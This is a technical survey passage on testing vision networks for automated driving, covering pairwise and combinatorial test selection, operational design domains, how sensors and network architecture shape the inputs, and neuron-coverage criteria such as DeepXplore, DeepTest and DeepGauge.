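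### Pairwise tests for a vision dataset

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch (2020) applied combinatorial testing to a scene in which a child crosses in front of a car at a junction with traffic lights. They described the scene with ten attributes, including fog, reflections on the road and the contrast between the pedestrian and the background, which gave 11,520 possible combinations. A rule that a wet or icy road always reflects, which they say they chose only as an illustration, removed 2,304 of these. An open-source program then covered the 321 valid pairs of attribute values with 21 tests and the triples with 73.

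The team already had eight simulated scenarios of this kind, which covered 175 of the pairs, or 54.5 per cent. The program added 15 tests to cover the rest. Random selection needed more tests. Over 100 trials, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually covered them all. For a model this small, a team that can easily run many simulations could simply run five times as many tests, chosen at random.

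Combinatorial selection is harder to replace when the model is large. Gladisch and colleagues also described roads and lanes with 15 attributes, which allow 1.8 trillion combinations, and covered all pairs with 420 tests. When they added road friction as a sixteenth attribute, they assumed the existing tests all had normal friction and covered the new pairs with another 63 tests.

They also measured the coverage of other people's datasets. For Cityscapes, whose labels mark each pixel as road, person, car and so on, they treated each of 34 label classes as an attribute that is either present in or absent from an image. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of the 2,244 pairs. The dataset contains no bad weather, but this does not lower the figure because weather is not one of the label classes. A person and a car also count as a covered pair if each fills 50 pixels, whether the person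 is standing in front of the car or on the other side of the image.

These experiments measured how varied the data are but did not run a perception network on the tests, so they cannot show whether pairwise sets expose more faults than other sets of the same size. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that did test a driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator. The tool generated combinations from an ODD and found situations in which Apollo hit crossing pedestrians or failed to make a simple right turn. Establishing how much covering combinations contributed to these findings would require a comparison with the same number of random tests.

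### What full pairwise coverage leaves out

Koopman and colleagues give the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian, which combines four conditions. A set of 24 pairwise tests contains fewer than one in ten of the four-way combinations, so it would probably miss this one. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* therefore recommends adding random tests.

The figure of 90 per cent also comes from conventional software, where a fault is often in a branch that runs only when two or three conditions hold. A neural network has no such branches, and many slight changes to an image may together cause an error that no two of them would cause. Testing small combinations may still work for neural networks, but evidence from conventional software does not establish that it does.

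There is a second gap because the tests vary only what is on the list. The city ODD includes parked vans but not what is painted on them, so an engineer who ran all 65,536 combinations would find the woman printed on the van only by luck.

*CIT4DNN* proposes a method that doesn't need a list. A generative model is trained to turn a short series of numbers into an image, and the tester combines values of those numbers in the same way as weather and lighting conditions. The resulting images can differ in ways that nobody has named, but only in ways that also occurred in the model's training images. Because the numbers have no fixed human meaning, it is hard to say what part of the ODD the tests have covered.

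Other researchers keep the named attributes but automate parts of the testing. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pretrained models to label existing images, then searches for combinations of attributes on which a network does badly. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues fill gaps in a dataset with synthetic images. Both approaches reduce the labour of testing a list of attributes, but neither identifies attributes missing from the list.

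The third gap is that a network can handle some images within a combination correctly and fail on others. The two images of a bend on which Pei and colleagues' network steered in opposite directions would both count as "bend, daylight, dry". If a network fails on one image in a hundred from such a combination, a single test has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, and it takes 69 tests to have an even chance. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests dividing each combination further until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each part. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources.

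### Cubes instead of a list of obstacles

Obstacles are the hardest attribute to list because almost any object can end up on the road. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) replace every obstacle with a plain cube and vary only its size and position. They place the cube in a micro-ODD, a part of the ODD small enough to test nearly exhaustively.

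The test vehicle was a simulated shunting locomotive in the Munich North freight yard. The micro-ODD consisted of one movement, from one track to another, under a clear sky between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The route was divided into four scenarios of increasing complexity, with eight variations in all, such as a cube on the locomotive's track or on the one beside it. Each variation ran once without a cube and once with a cube of each of six sizes, from 0.5 to 3 metres, making 56 runs. The software grouped the lidar points into clusters and stopped the locomotive for any sufficiently large cluster in its path, without classifying it.

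When the cube stood on the locomotive's own track, the software reliably detected it up to an edge length of almost 2 metres. At 2 metres, detection was intermittent, and the software missed all larger cubes, including one roughly the size of a freight wagon. The clustering program was running with its default settings. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easier to detect than small ones might have tried the half-metre cube, seen the locomotive stop, and ended the test there.

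The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track. Its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so the software slightly misplaced the locomotive's path on curves, and the cubes appeared to be in the way. The tests with cubes thus revealed a fault unrelated to obstacle recognition.

Both results come from one program in simulation, and the 2-metre limit is not evidence about a car's lidar. The cube is also a limitation for road vehicles. It suits a detector that registers only whether something is in the way, but it cannot test whether a camera network recognises a child or whether the prediction software forecasts that she will run.

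### Ice, low sun and the frequency of combinations

In a balanced pairwise set for the city ODD, about a quarter of the tests would take place on ice. This helps to find faults on ice but distorts any average. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7 per cent. Testers therefore need to know how often each combination occurs to estimate how often a car will fail in service.

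The tempting shortcut is to look up each condition separately and multiply. Suppose a fleet drives 5 per cent of its annual miles on icy roads and 5 per cent with the sun low. Multiplying gives 0.25 per cent, or 500,000 miles out of 200 million. But all the ice comes in winter. If the fleet drives a quarter of its miles then, a fifth of its winter miles are icy. The sun is low more often in winter too, say on 11 per cent of the miles compared with 3 per cent in the rest of the year, which still averages 5 per cent. The combined frequency is then

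$$0.25 \cdot 0.20 \cdot 0.11 = 0.0055,$$

or 1.1 million miles, more than twice the first estimate. Even this assumes that within the winter the two are independent. Ice that forms overnight and melts by noon would push the figure higher.

Multiplying frequencies can also overestimate how often two conditions coincide. Heavy cloud usually hides the sun, so heavy rain with dazzling sunlight is rarer than the product of their separate frequencies. If we know only that ice and low sun each have a frequency of 5 per cent, their combined frequency could be anywhere from zero, if they never coincide, to 5 per cent, if they always do.

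Wiesbrock's method adds probabilities to an ontology, a structured list of the things in an ODD with their attributes and relations. An expert enters how often each attribute value occurs, which weather records can supply, and describes how the attributes depend on one another. An algorithm uses both to compute how often combinations of values occur.

The simplest dependency is a prohibition, such as "no snow when it is warm". Suppose it is cold 30 per cent of the time and snows 10 per cent of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, warm snow would occur 7 per cent of the time and cold snow 3 per cent. The prohibition rules out warm snow, so cold snow must occur 10 per cent of the time.

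| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

For looser dependencies the expert draws a curve. Temperature, for example, tends to rise until midday and then fall. Let $F(i)$ be the temperature class that the curve gives for time of day $i$, and $p(i,j)$ the probability that time $i$ and temperature class $j$ occur together. The algorithm looks for the table of probabilities that solves

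$$\min_{p} \sum_{i,j} |j - F(i)| \; p(i,j),$$

while keeping the row and column totals equal to the known frequencies. This is a transport problem, a standard kind of optimisation that finds the cheapest way to move given amounts to given places. A further setting adds noise, because real weather does not follow the curve exactly.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, with weather, tracks and signals. He also reports that in his group's earlier experiments even rough frequency models did much better than combinatorial selection. That advantage applies to estimating average performance. Drawing tests by frequency is a poor way to find rare faults, because a combination that occurs on one mile in 160,000 would probably not appear among 10,000 tests. A team can run a combinatorial set to look for faults and then, as Wiesbrock also describes, weight each result by the frequency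 of its combination. The accuracy of the weighted average depends on the expert's curves and on the number of tests.

### Traffic scenes as graphs

The attribute table also describes busy streets poorly. It has one row for the nearest pedestrian, but a scene may contain three pedestrians and a dozen cars, and the relations between them are often what matters. A table with a row for every possible road user and every relation between them would be enormous and mostly empty.

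Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe each scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, labelled with its speed and lane. An edge between two nodes records the distance between them and whether one leads or follows the other, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes the opposite way. They drew 18 small graphs by hand for typical situations, such as a car following another while a third drives in the next lane. A search program checks whether any part of a scene's graph matches one of these, no matter how many other road users are present.

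They compared 17,000 scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator. At junctions, cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, occurred in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulation, at 42.3 per cent compared with 31.8. Even when both datasets contained a pattern, the speeds could differ. For example, in the pattern with a car in the next lane, the simulated scenes had too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second.

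A team that relied on those simulated scenes would barely have tested cut-outs at junctions, and a list of weather and road types would not have revealed the gap. The gap comes from the script that generated the traffic, so another script for the same simulator might close it. The article also reports how often two patterns occur in the same scene, but those figures are hard to interpret because some of the names, such as "overtaking", do not match any of the 18 patterns it lists.

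The 18 patterns accounted for 62 per cent of the road users overall, so more than a third belonged to no known pattern. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore also trained a network to place similar graphs close together in a 192-dimensional space, where testers can look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby. Neither method has a type of graph edge to show that one road user hides another. A graph of the Santa Monica collision would include the SUV and the girl as two nodes in a queue of traffic, but would not record that the Waymo car could not see her. Users can add attributes to the graph, but as with the table, somebody has to think of them first.

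### The edge of the ODD

A developer whose car copes badly with heavy rain can exclude heavy rain from the ODD. Corner cases in heavy rain then need no testing as long as the car never drives in it, but heavy rain can start during a trip.

A car whose ODD ends at 10 millimetres of rain an hour may set off with passengers in a light shower that soon exceeds that limit. The system then has to recognise that the rain is too heavy and bring the car to a safe stop, a state known in J3016 as a minimal risk condition. If it takes one minute to confirm the rainfall and two more to reach a suitable place to stop, a car at 25 mph covers about two kilometres outside its ODD. If it stops at once, it may block a lane in poor visibility. Neither problem arises if the ODD includes heavy rain and the car is designed to drive through it.

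The car can also fail to detect correctly whether conditions are within its ODD. Its sensors may register spray from a lorry as a downpour, so the car pulls over on a day with hardly any rain. Conversely, a wet road can freeze at dusk with little visible change, so a car whose ODD excludes ice may drive on without detecting it.

A narrower ODD can increase the number of such exits. If the developer lowers the rain limit from 10 millimetres to 5, the car no longer has to drive through moderate rain, but more showers exceed the limit, so more trips end early at the kerb. The operator can prevent some of these exits by refusing trips when the forecast is poor, but this makes the service less useful.

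Covering arrays contain none of these cases if the conditions stay constant within each test. An attribute with four values allows 12 changes, so the city ODD has 96 single changes. Pairing each change with every value of the other seven attributes gives 2,688 combinations, six times the number of pairs in the original list. The test oracle also has to change during the test, because continuing to drive is correct in moderate rain but a failure once the rain exceeds the limit. Some tests also have to go beyond the ODD, to the worst conditions that can develop before the car stops. If the limit is 10 millimetres of rain an hour, rain can intensify by 5 millimetres an hour every minute, and stopping takes three minutes, the tests have to cover rain of up to 25 millimetres an hour.

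## How sensors and network architecture change the input space

"Moderate rain, dusk, parked vans" describes the same street for every car that drives down it, but the network in each car receives different data. Schmidt and colleagues treat the sensor as a function $S$ that turns a road scene $s$ into data. Most systems then preprocess the data, for example by shrinking or cropping an image. If $g$ stands for the preprocessing, the network receives

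$$x = g(S(s)).$$

Both functions lose information. A street can produce the same image whether or not a child is hidden behind a van, and no network can tell from that image alone whether she is there. The functions also differ between designs, so a scene can be easy for one car and hard for another.

A single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of 6,220,800 bytes, three for each pixel, so there are $256^{6{,}220{,}800}$ possible images, a number with about 15 million digits. Real road images are only a tiny fraction of these, but if noise can raise or lower each value by one, a single scene still has $3^{6{,}220{,}800}$ possible images, a number with about 3 million digits. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody can specify an ODD at the level of pixels. Developers can only describe it in words and record data in varied real conditions, so that the data include details nobody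 has specified.

### A pedestrian at 50 metres

The height of an object in the image is

$$h = \frac{f H}{Z},$$

where $H$ is its real height, $Z$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres is 34 pixels tall.

Most vision networks reduce the image to a coarser grid of features before they look for objects. The stride is the number of pixels along each side of a grid cell. A pedestrian about 32 pixels tall in the image spans about two cells at a stride of 16 and about one at a stride of 32.

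| Design | Height in the image | Height in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, stride 16 | 34 pixels | 2.1 cells |
| Full image, stride 32 | 34 pixels | 1.1 cells |
| Image at half size, stride 16 | 17 pixels | 1.1 cells |
| Image at half size, stride 32 | 17 pixels | 0.5 cells |
| Focal length of 2,000 pixels, stride 32 | 68 pixels | 2.1 cells |

*SDD-YOLO* (2026), which describes a detector for small drones, gives the same arithmetic for a target 8 pixels wide. At a stride of 8, the target shrinks to a single cell, which is too little to locate it reliably, so the detector adds a grid with a stride of 4.

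A pedestrian who occupies only one cell can still be detected, because that cell also takes in pixels from its surroundings. The average effect of larger strides can be small. In *UniMamba* (2025), a lidar detector scored 68.5 out of 100 with its best strides and 67.9 with the largest. But these scores average over near and far objects, so they could hide a larger loss among distant pedestrians.

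The longer focal length in the last row narrows the camera's field of view from 88 degrees to 51, so a child five metres ahead and three metres to the side is no longer in the image.

### Resolution, cropping and delay

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested how smaller images affect a complete drive. Their network steered a car through the CARLA simulator using one camera. When they reduced the images to three quarters of their width and height, the car committed many more traffic-light violations but left its lane about as often as before. They attribute the difference to the small size of the lights. The network had first learned to drive on full-size images, so some of the extra violations may come from less training on small ones. They also ran each setting only twelve times, across four routes.

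The same pattern appears outside driving. In *Dynamic Resolution Routing for Efficient Egocentric Grounding* (2026), which is about finding objects in first-person video, scaling the images down to 50 per cent lowered the score by 10.7 per cent for small objects and 6.3 per cent for large ones.

Larger images take longer to process. In a convolutional network, the type Weng and Yun used, computation grows with the area of the image, so the reduced images needed only about 56 per cent as much. When they added delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car still completed more than 90 per cent of its routes, but at 200 milliseconds it completed fewer than 10 per cent. Enlarging the images to make distant lights easier to detect may therefore make it harder for the car to avoid a child who suddenly steps out.

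Weng and Yun used small images by default and full-size ones near traffic lights. Red-light violations fell from 42 with small images throughout to 15 with this approach. Switching between image sizes required the lights' locations, which a real car could get from a map. A temporary light at roadworks would then be a new corner case, because the map may not include it.

Cropping can remove an object altogether. Suppose a traffic light hangs 3.5 metres above a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. In the full image, the light stays visible until the car is 6.5 metres away. If the developers cut off the top quarter of the image to save computation, the light disappears at 13 metres. A car waiting ten metres away then cannot detect when the light turns green.

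### More than one frame

A single image does not show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is standing still or walking. A network that receives several frames can estimate the pedestrian's speed and may retain information about a child who has just disappeared behind a van. But at 30 frames a second, sixteen frames cover only about half a second, so a child who has been behind the van for longer does not appear in any of them.

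Extra frames don't always help. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to drive on a rural road on dry summer days and tested them in a simulator under other conditions. A network given one frame succeeded in 57.2 per cent of these tests, and a similar network given sixteen frames succeeded in 49.2 per cent. But in the conditions they had trained on, the sixteen-frame network succeeded only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the single-frame network. Changing one condition, such as the season, lowered the sixteen-frame network's success rate by less than one percentage point, compared with 37 points for the single-frame network. The sixteen-frame network's lower score therefore reflects the difficulty of training it more than any harm from the extra frames.

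### Cameras and lidar together

The lidar detects a flat surface where the van has a woman printed on its side, so a network that uses both camera and lidar data has the information it needs to recognize that the woman is a picture. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training.

Combining sensors also creates inputs that no single sensor could produce. If the camera image and the lidar scan are 50 milliseconds apart, a car crossing at 30 mph moves 67 centimetres between them, and its outline in the image no longer matches its lidar points. One sensor can also fail while the other works. Fusion methods often convert both kinds of data into a shared bird's-eye view. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that this approach performs substantially worse when one sensor's data are missing or corrupted.

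Some faults harm fusion more than others. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) lost an average of 6.7 points out of 100 across a standard set of corruptions, but fewer than 3 each for bad weather and distorted objects. The other faults, which include missing data and misaligned sensors, must therefore have caused above-average losses. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports good results when both sensors work, but only modest gains when camera and lidar degrade together, and a weakness in snow. So fusion helps with a dazzled camera, but conditions that affect both sensors at once remain a problem.

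The sensor that deserves more weight can even vary between objects in the same scene. A distant pedestrian may fill 34 pixels but return only three lidar points, while a nearby one in deep shadow may show clearly in the lidar data but be almost invisible to the camera. The system in *SARFusion* (2026) therefore chooses between camera, lidar and a combination for each object, but a wrong choice can also cause it to miss a pedestrian.

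Testers cannot reliably imitate a low-resolution lidar by deleting beams from a high-resolution one, because the thinned scans can cause failures that the real sensor does not. *RESOLVE* (2026) compares real and thinned scans from roadside sensors. A detector scored 0.95 out of 1 for pedestrians with a real 16-beam lidar, but the score was 30 to 44 per cent lower with thinned scans from 64-beam or 128-beam lidars.

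### Two networks, one training set

Two networks can also classify the same inputs differently. Suppose each network detects pedestrians using only two numbers: $a$ is 1 if an object is shaped like a person, and $b$ is 1 if it is at the roadside. In the training data, every pedestrian is at the roadside ($a=1$, $b=1$), and every other object is in the lane and not shaped like a person ($a=0$, $b=0$). One network learns the score $a$ and the other learns $0.4a + 0.6b$. Both report a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5.

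| Object | Score of the first network | Score of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside (in training) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Car in the lane (in training) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pedestrian in the lane (new) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Post at the roadside (new) | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Both networks classify the training data perfectly, but the second misses the pedestrian in the lane and reports the post as a person. The training data favours neither network, so the choice between them depends on the inductive bias. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) defines inductive bias as the assumptions and choices that determine, before training, which functions a network can learn. These include the network architecture, the training method and the starting weights.

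A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, which pushes it towards recognising objects regardless of where they appear. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position and can easily learn to depend on location. Schmidt and colleagues similarly argue that known objects in odd places are corner cases only for a model that depends on location.

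*MLP-Mixer* (2021) shows the bias by training a convolutional network and a Mixer with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. The scrambling is reversible, so it loses no information. Yet the convolutional network's accuracy fell by about 75 per cent, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. The Mixer relies on this less, and its accuracy fell by about 45 per cent.

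### Convolution or attention

A filter in a convolutional network typically covers 3 by 3 pixels. After $n$ such layers with a stride of 1, each output depends on a square $2n+1$ pixels wide, so it takes 17 layers to span the 34-pixel pedestrian. Larger strides reduce the number of layers needed. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch use information from every other patch within a single layer. *Fast-COS* (2025) argues that the limited reach of convolution causes problems with partly hidden objects, which are common in traffic. A transformer could more easily connect a sleeve at one end of a van with a shoe visible under the van.

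Mallak and Maalouf tested three networks, all trained on the same recordings, under unfamiliar conditions. The fully connected network succeeded in 36.9 per cent of runs, the convolutional network in 40.4 per cent and the transformer in 57.2 per cent. Each run lasted less than seven seconds, so these rates do not measure how safely the networks would complete a full journey.

They also gave transformers image features from large pretrained models. The best of these, BLIP-2, raised success to 88.5 per cent but took more than two seconds per image, during which a car at 17 mph covers about 18 metres. It also changed which conditions were hard. Across all the networks, switching from day to night and from country to city each lowered success by about 31 per cent on average. With BLIP-2, the switch to night lowered it by only 8 points and the switch to the city by 39. A tester who had concentrated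 on night driving because of the earlier networks would have been testing the easier of the two changes for BLIP-2.

Transformers do not always outperform convolutional networks. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of the same detector, of almost equal size, on aerial images. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on one dataset, and the gap narrowed on a larger one. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) finds transformers more reliable when the appearance of objects changes, but not when their geometry does. It adds that transformers often have more parameters and more pretraining, so attention itself may not explain the advantage.

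### The list of classes

A detector with a closed list must assign every object it reports to a class it knows. Many convert the scores $z_i$ for the classes into percentages with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a network scores an object 3 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car", it gives "pedestrian" 84 per cent. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same percentage, although they may mean that the object fits none of the classes. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading such percentages as the probability that the classification is correct. If the network classifies someone on an electric scooter as a pedestrian and the prediction software assumes walking pace, it will predict that the rider travels about 3 metres in two seconds. A rider going 12 mph covers nearly 11 metres in that time.

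An open list allows the answer "unknown". The detectors that Schmidt and colleagues use calculate an uncertainty for each pixel,

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k \kappa_k},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\kappa_k$ grows with the evidence for class $k$. With three classes and a $\kappa$ of 1 for each, $u$ is 1. If the $\kappa$ for "pedestrian" rises to 28, $u$ falls to 0.1. The developer chooses the value above which an object counts as unknown. If that value is too low, a pedestrian in costume becomes an unknown object. If it is too high, the scooter rider becomes a pedestrian again.

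### Modules or a single network

In a modular system, a small error can grow at the boundary between modules. If perception passes on only objects with a confidence above 0.5 and gives a half-hidden child 0.49, the planner receives no information about the child. An end-to-end network has no such cut-off, so weak evidence of a child can still slow the car. But if the network learns only from human drivers' actions, it learns little about pedestrians from the many cases in which drivers passed them without braking. Its hard inputs are therefore more likely to be situations in which drivers rarely had to react.

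This comparison is based on how the designs work. Mallak and Maalouf call modular systems reliable but prone to compounding errors, yet neither they nor Weng and Yun ran a modular system alongside their end-to-end networks.

### Corner cases that belong to one architecture

Houben and colleagues argue that some corner cases are specific to a network's type or layout. The search must then consider the model and the input together, which makes it more complex and makes earlier findings less transferable. They do not estimate how many corner cases are of this kind.

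Meding and colleagues' results suggest that many inputs that are hard for one network are not hard for others. They compared eleven very different networks, including convolutional ones and transformers, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 46.0 per cent of the images, at least ten of the networks were right, and on 11.5 per cent, at least ten were wrong. Only the other 42.5 per cent could reveal differences between the networks, and there many pairs made nearly independent errors. The percentages would be different for street scenes and newer networks, but a test set consisting mostly of very easy and very hard images would make different architectures look more alike than they are.

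This affects how testers describe a failure. If they report that the system missed a pedestrian at 50 metres, adding her height in the image (34 pixels) and the network's stride (32) shows how much detail was available to the network. Another team whose camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels would have to place the pedestrian at 100 metres to reproduce those 34 pixels. If its network also uses lidar, the inputs will still differ, because the same lidar returns only about a quarter as many points from her at twice the distance.

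## Coverage measured inside the network

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. It does not require testers to list weather and traffic conditions in advance.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron counts as active on an input if its output, the activation, exceeds a threshold $t$. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are active on at least one test. For a set of neurons $N$ and a set of tests $T$,

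$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula that Pei and colleagues printed has "for all" tests, but their text makes clear that one is enough.)

Suppose a network has four neurons and a tester runs three images through it:

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
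| Child beside a van | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Empty road at dusk | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, neurons 1 and 2 are active at least once, so coverage is 50 per cent. The image of the child activates both, so the other two images add no coverage. Coverage rises to 75 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and to 100 per cent with a threshold of 0. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

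They justify the measure by arguing that different content activates different neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two images of different digits each activated about 84 neurons and had 46 of them in common on average, while two images of the same digit had 74 in common. The measure therefore responds to large differences in content.

Neuron coverage is less sensitive to small objects. In convolutional networks, Tian and colleagues average each filter's outputs over the whole image into one number. For an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels and a stride of 32, each filter outputs a grid of about 2,040 cells. If a filter outputs 1 in the two cells that contain a distant pedestrian in the road and 0 everywhere else, its average is about 0.001. Adding the pedestrian to a test may therefore not increase coverage.

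### DeepXplore and the search for disagreement

Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage into DeepXplore, a program that alters an image until several networks disagree about it. It starts from an image that all the networks assign to the same class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and changes the pixels to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms favor inputs for which network $j$ stops predicting $c$ while the other networks still predict it. The third term raises coverage by favoring inputs that activate the neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the terms.

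Suppose three networks each give "car" a score of 0.9, the inactive neuron outputs 0.2, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.1. The sum is 0.92. If a darker image lowers two of the scores to 0.85 and the third to 0.4, and raises the neuron to 0.6, the sum grows to 1.36. To find such changes, the program calculates how each pixel affects the sum and adjusts the pixels in small steps. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

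DeepXplore allows only certain changes to an image, because unrestricted changes could produce one that no camera would capture. For example, it can make the whole image lighter or darker, or add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

For driving, Pei and colleagues compared three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network, all trained on the same Udacity recordings. For each network, the program started from 2,000 ordinary road images and found between 1,720 and 1,930 altered versions on which the networks disagreed. The experiment did not measure how often a car would encounter such images.

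The benefit of the coverage term is less clear. In three comparisons on handwritten digits, the program found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without it, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. Pei and colleagues argue that the smaller sets were more diverse, because their images differed more from the originals. But the program could only lighten or darken the digits in this experiment, so a larger difference means a larger change in brightness, which is a weak form of diversity.

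### DeepTest and altered road images

DeepTest, a program by Tian and colleagues, tests one network at a time. It applies two randomly chosen changes to a road image, such as a rotation and a blur, and keeps the result if it activates a neuron that no earlier image had activated. It then alters the new image further, favoring changes that have already raised coverage, and moves on to another image after too many failed attempts.

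The three Udacity networks tested are Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo. Artificial rain and fog were added to the images separately from the search. The table counts an output as a failure if it violates the metamorphic relation with $\lambda = 5$. Rambo's coverage combines its three parts, and Chauffeur's includes only the part that processes single images.

| Network | Coverage with 100 original images | Coverage after the search | Failures in rain | Failures in fog | Failures from the search |
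|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 46% | 88% | 650 | 201 | 89 |
| Epoch | 25% | 51% | 64 | 135 | 65 |
| Rambo | 79% | 89% | 27 | 4,112 | 666 |

The coverage-guided search clearly raises coverage, but it produced only 820 of the 6,339 failures, or 13 per cent. The others came from rain, fog and single changes such as blur, which the program applied without regard to coverage. To show what coverage contributed, Tian and colleagues would have had to compare the search with an equal number of random combinations.

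The totals also depend on the tolerance. With $\lambda = 10$, the number of failures in rain falls from 741 to 63. Tian and colleagues checked the reported failures by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms.

The failures were useful for training. After Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with some of the rainy and foggy images, its mean squared error on other foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10. This is good evidence for adding artificial weather to the training data, but it does not depend on neuron coverage.

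Tian and colleagues report that the number of neurons an image activates correlates with the steering angle, which they take as evidence that coverage reflects behaviour. The correlation is strong for Epoch (0.78) but weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). With so many images, even a correlation of −0.10 is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation. A correlation with steering angle also doesn't establish a correlation with errors, since a network can be right to steer sharply.

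### Dividing each neuron's range

Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.51 and one of 0.99 as the same. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures based on the training data. They first record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training images, then divide this range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n, \dots, S_k^n$. Their k-multisection coverage is the share of all sections that the tests reach:

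$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{S_i^n : out(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

A second measure, boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has one region above its range and one below it, so

$$NBC(T) = \frac{|\text{neurons above their range}| + |\text{neurons below their range}|}{2\,|N|},$$

where a neuron counts if at least one test drives it there.

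Suppose all four neurons in the earlier example had outputs between 0 and 0.8 in training, and $k$ is 4, so each section is 0.2 wide. The three images reach one section of neuron 1, three of neuron 2, one of neuron 3 and three of neuron 4. Together they cover 8 of the 16 sections, or 50 per cent. The image of the empty road also gives neuron 1 an output of 0.9, which is above its range, so boundary coverage is one in eight, or 12.5 per cent.

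Ma and colleagues call the regions outside a neuron's training range corner-case regions, which gives "corner case" yet another meaning. An unusually bright but harmless image may drive a neuron out of its range, and the network may miss a child even though every neuron stays well within its range.

They tested the measures on digits and ImageNet photographs by adding adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool the network. Coverage generally rose, and they concluded that higher coverage may improve the chance of finding defects. However, the digit experiments compared 10,000 images with 20,000, and adding images can never lower coverage.

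For two of the three digit-recognition networks, adding 10,000 images from one attack did not raise the share of neurons driven above their training range, which stayed at 13.5 per cent in one network and 14.9 per cent in the other. A tester relying on that measure would have discarded all 10,000 images as redundant, although they were made to cause errors.

Later researchers made the criteria even stricter. *Themis* (2024) lists measures that count combinations of neurons in the same layer and paths of linked neurons through several layers. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs. If each neuron is either active or inactive, each pair has four possible states, so the tests must cover 19,800 combinations for that layer alone.

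### Distance from the training data

All these measures count neurons, so they reveal little about any single image. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) instead measures how far an image's activations are from those of the training images. The activation trace $\alpha(x)$ of an image $x$ is the list of the chosen neurons' outputs for that image. Two images count as similar if their traces are close, even if their pixels differ.

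For a classifier, the calculation has two steps. The first finds the training image $x_a$ with the closest trace among those the network assigns to the same class as $x$. The second finds $x_b$, the closest training image to $x_a$ that the network assigns to another class. The surprise is the ratio

$$DSA(x) = \frac{\|\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\|}.$$

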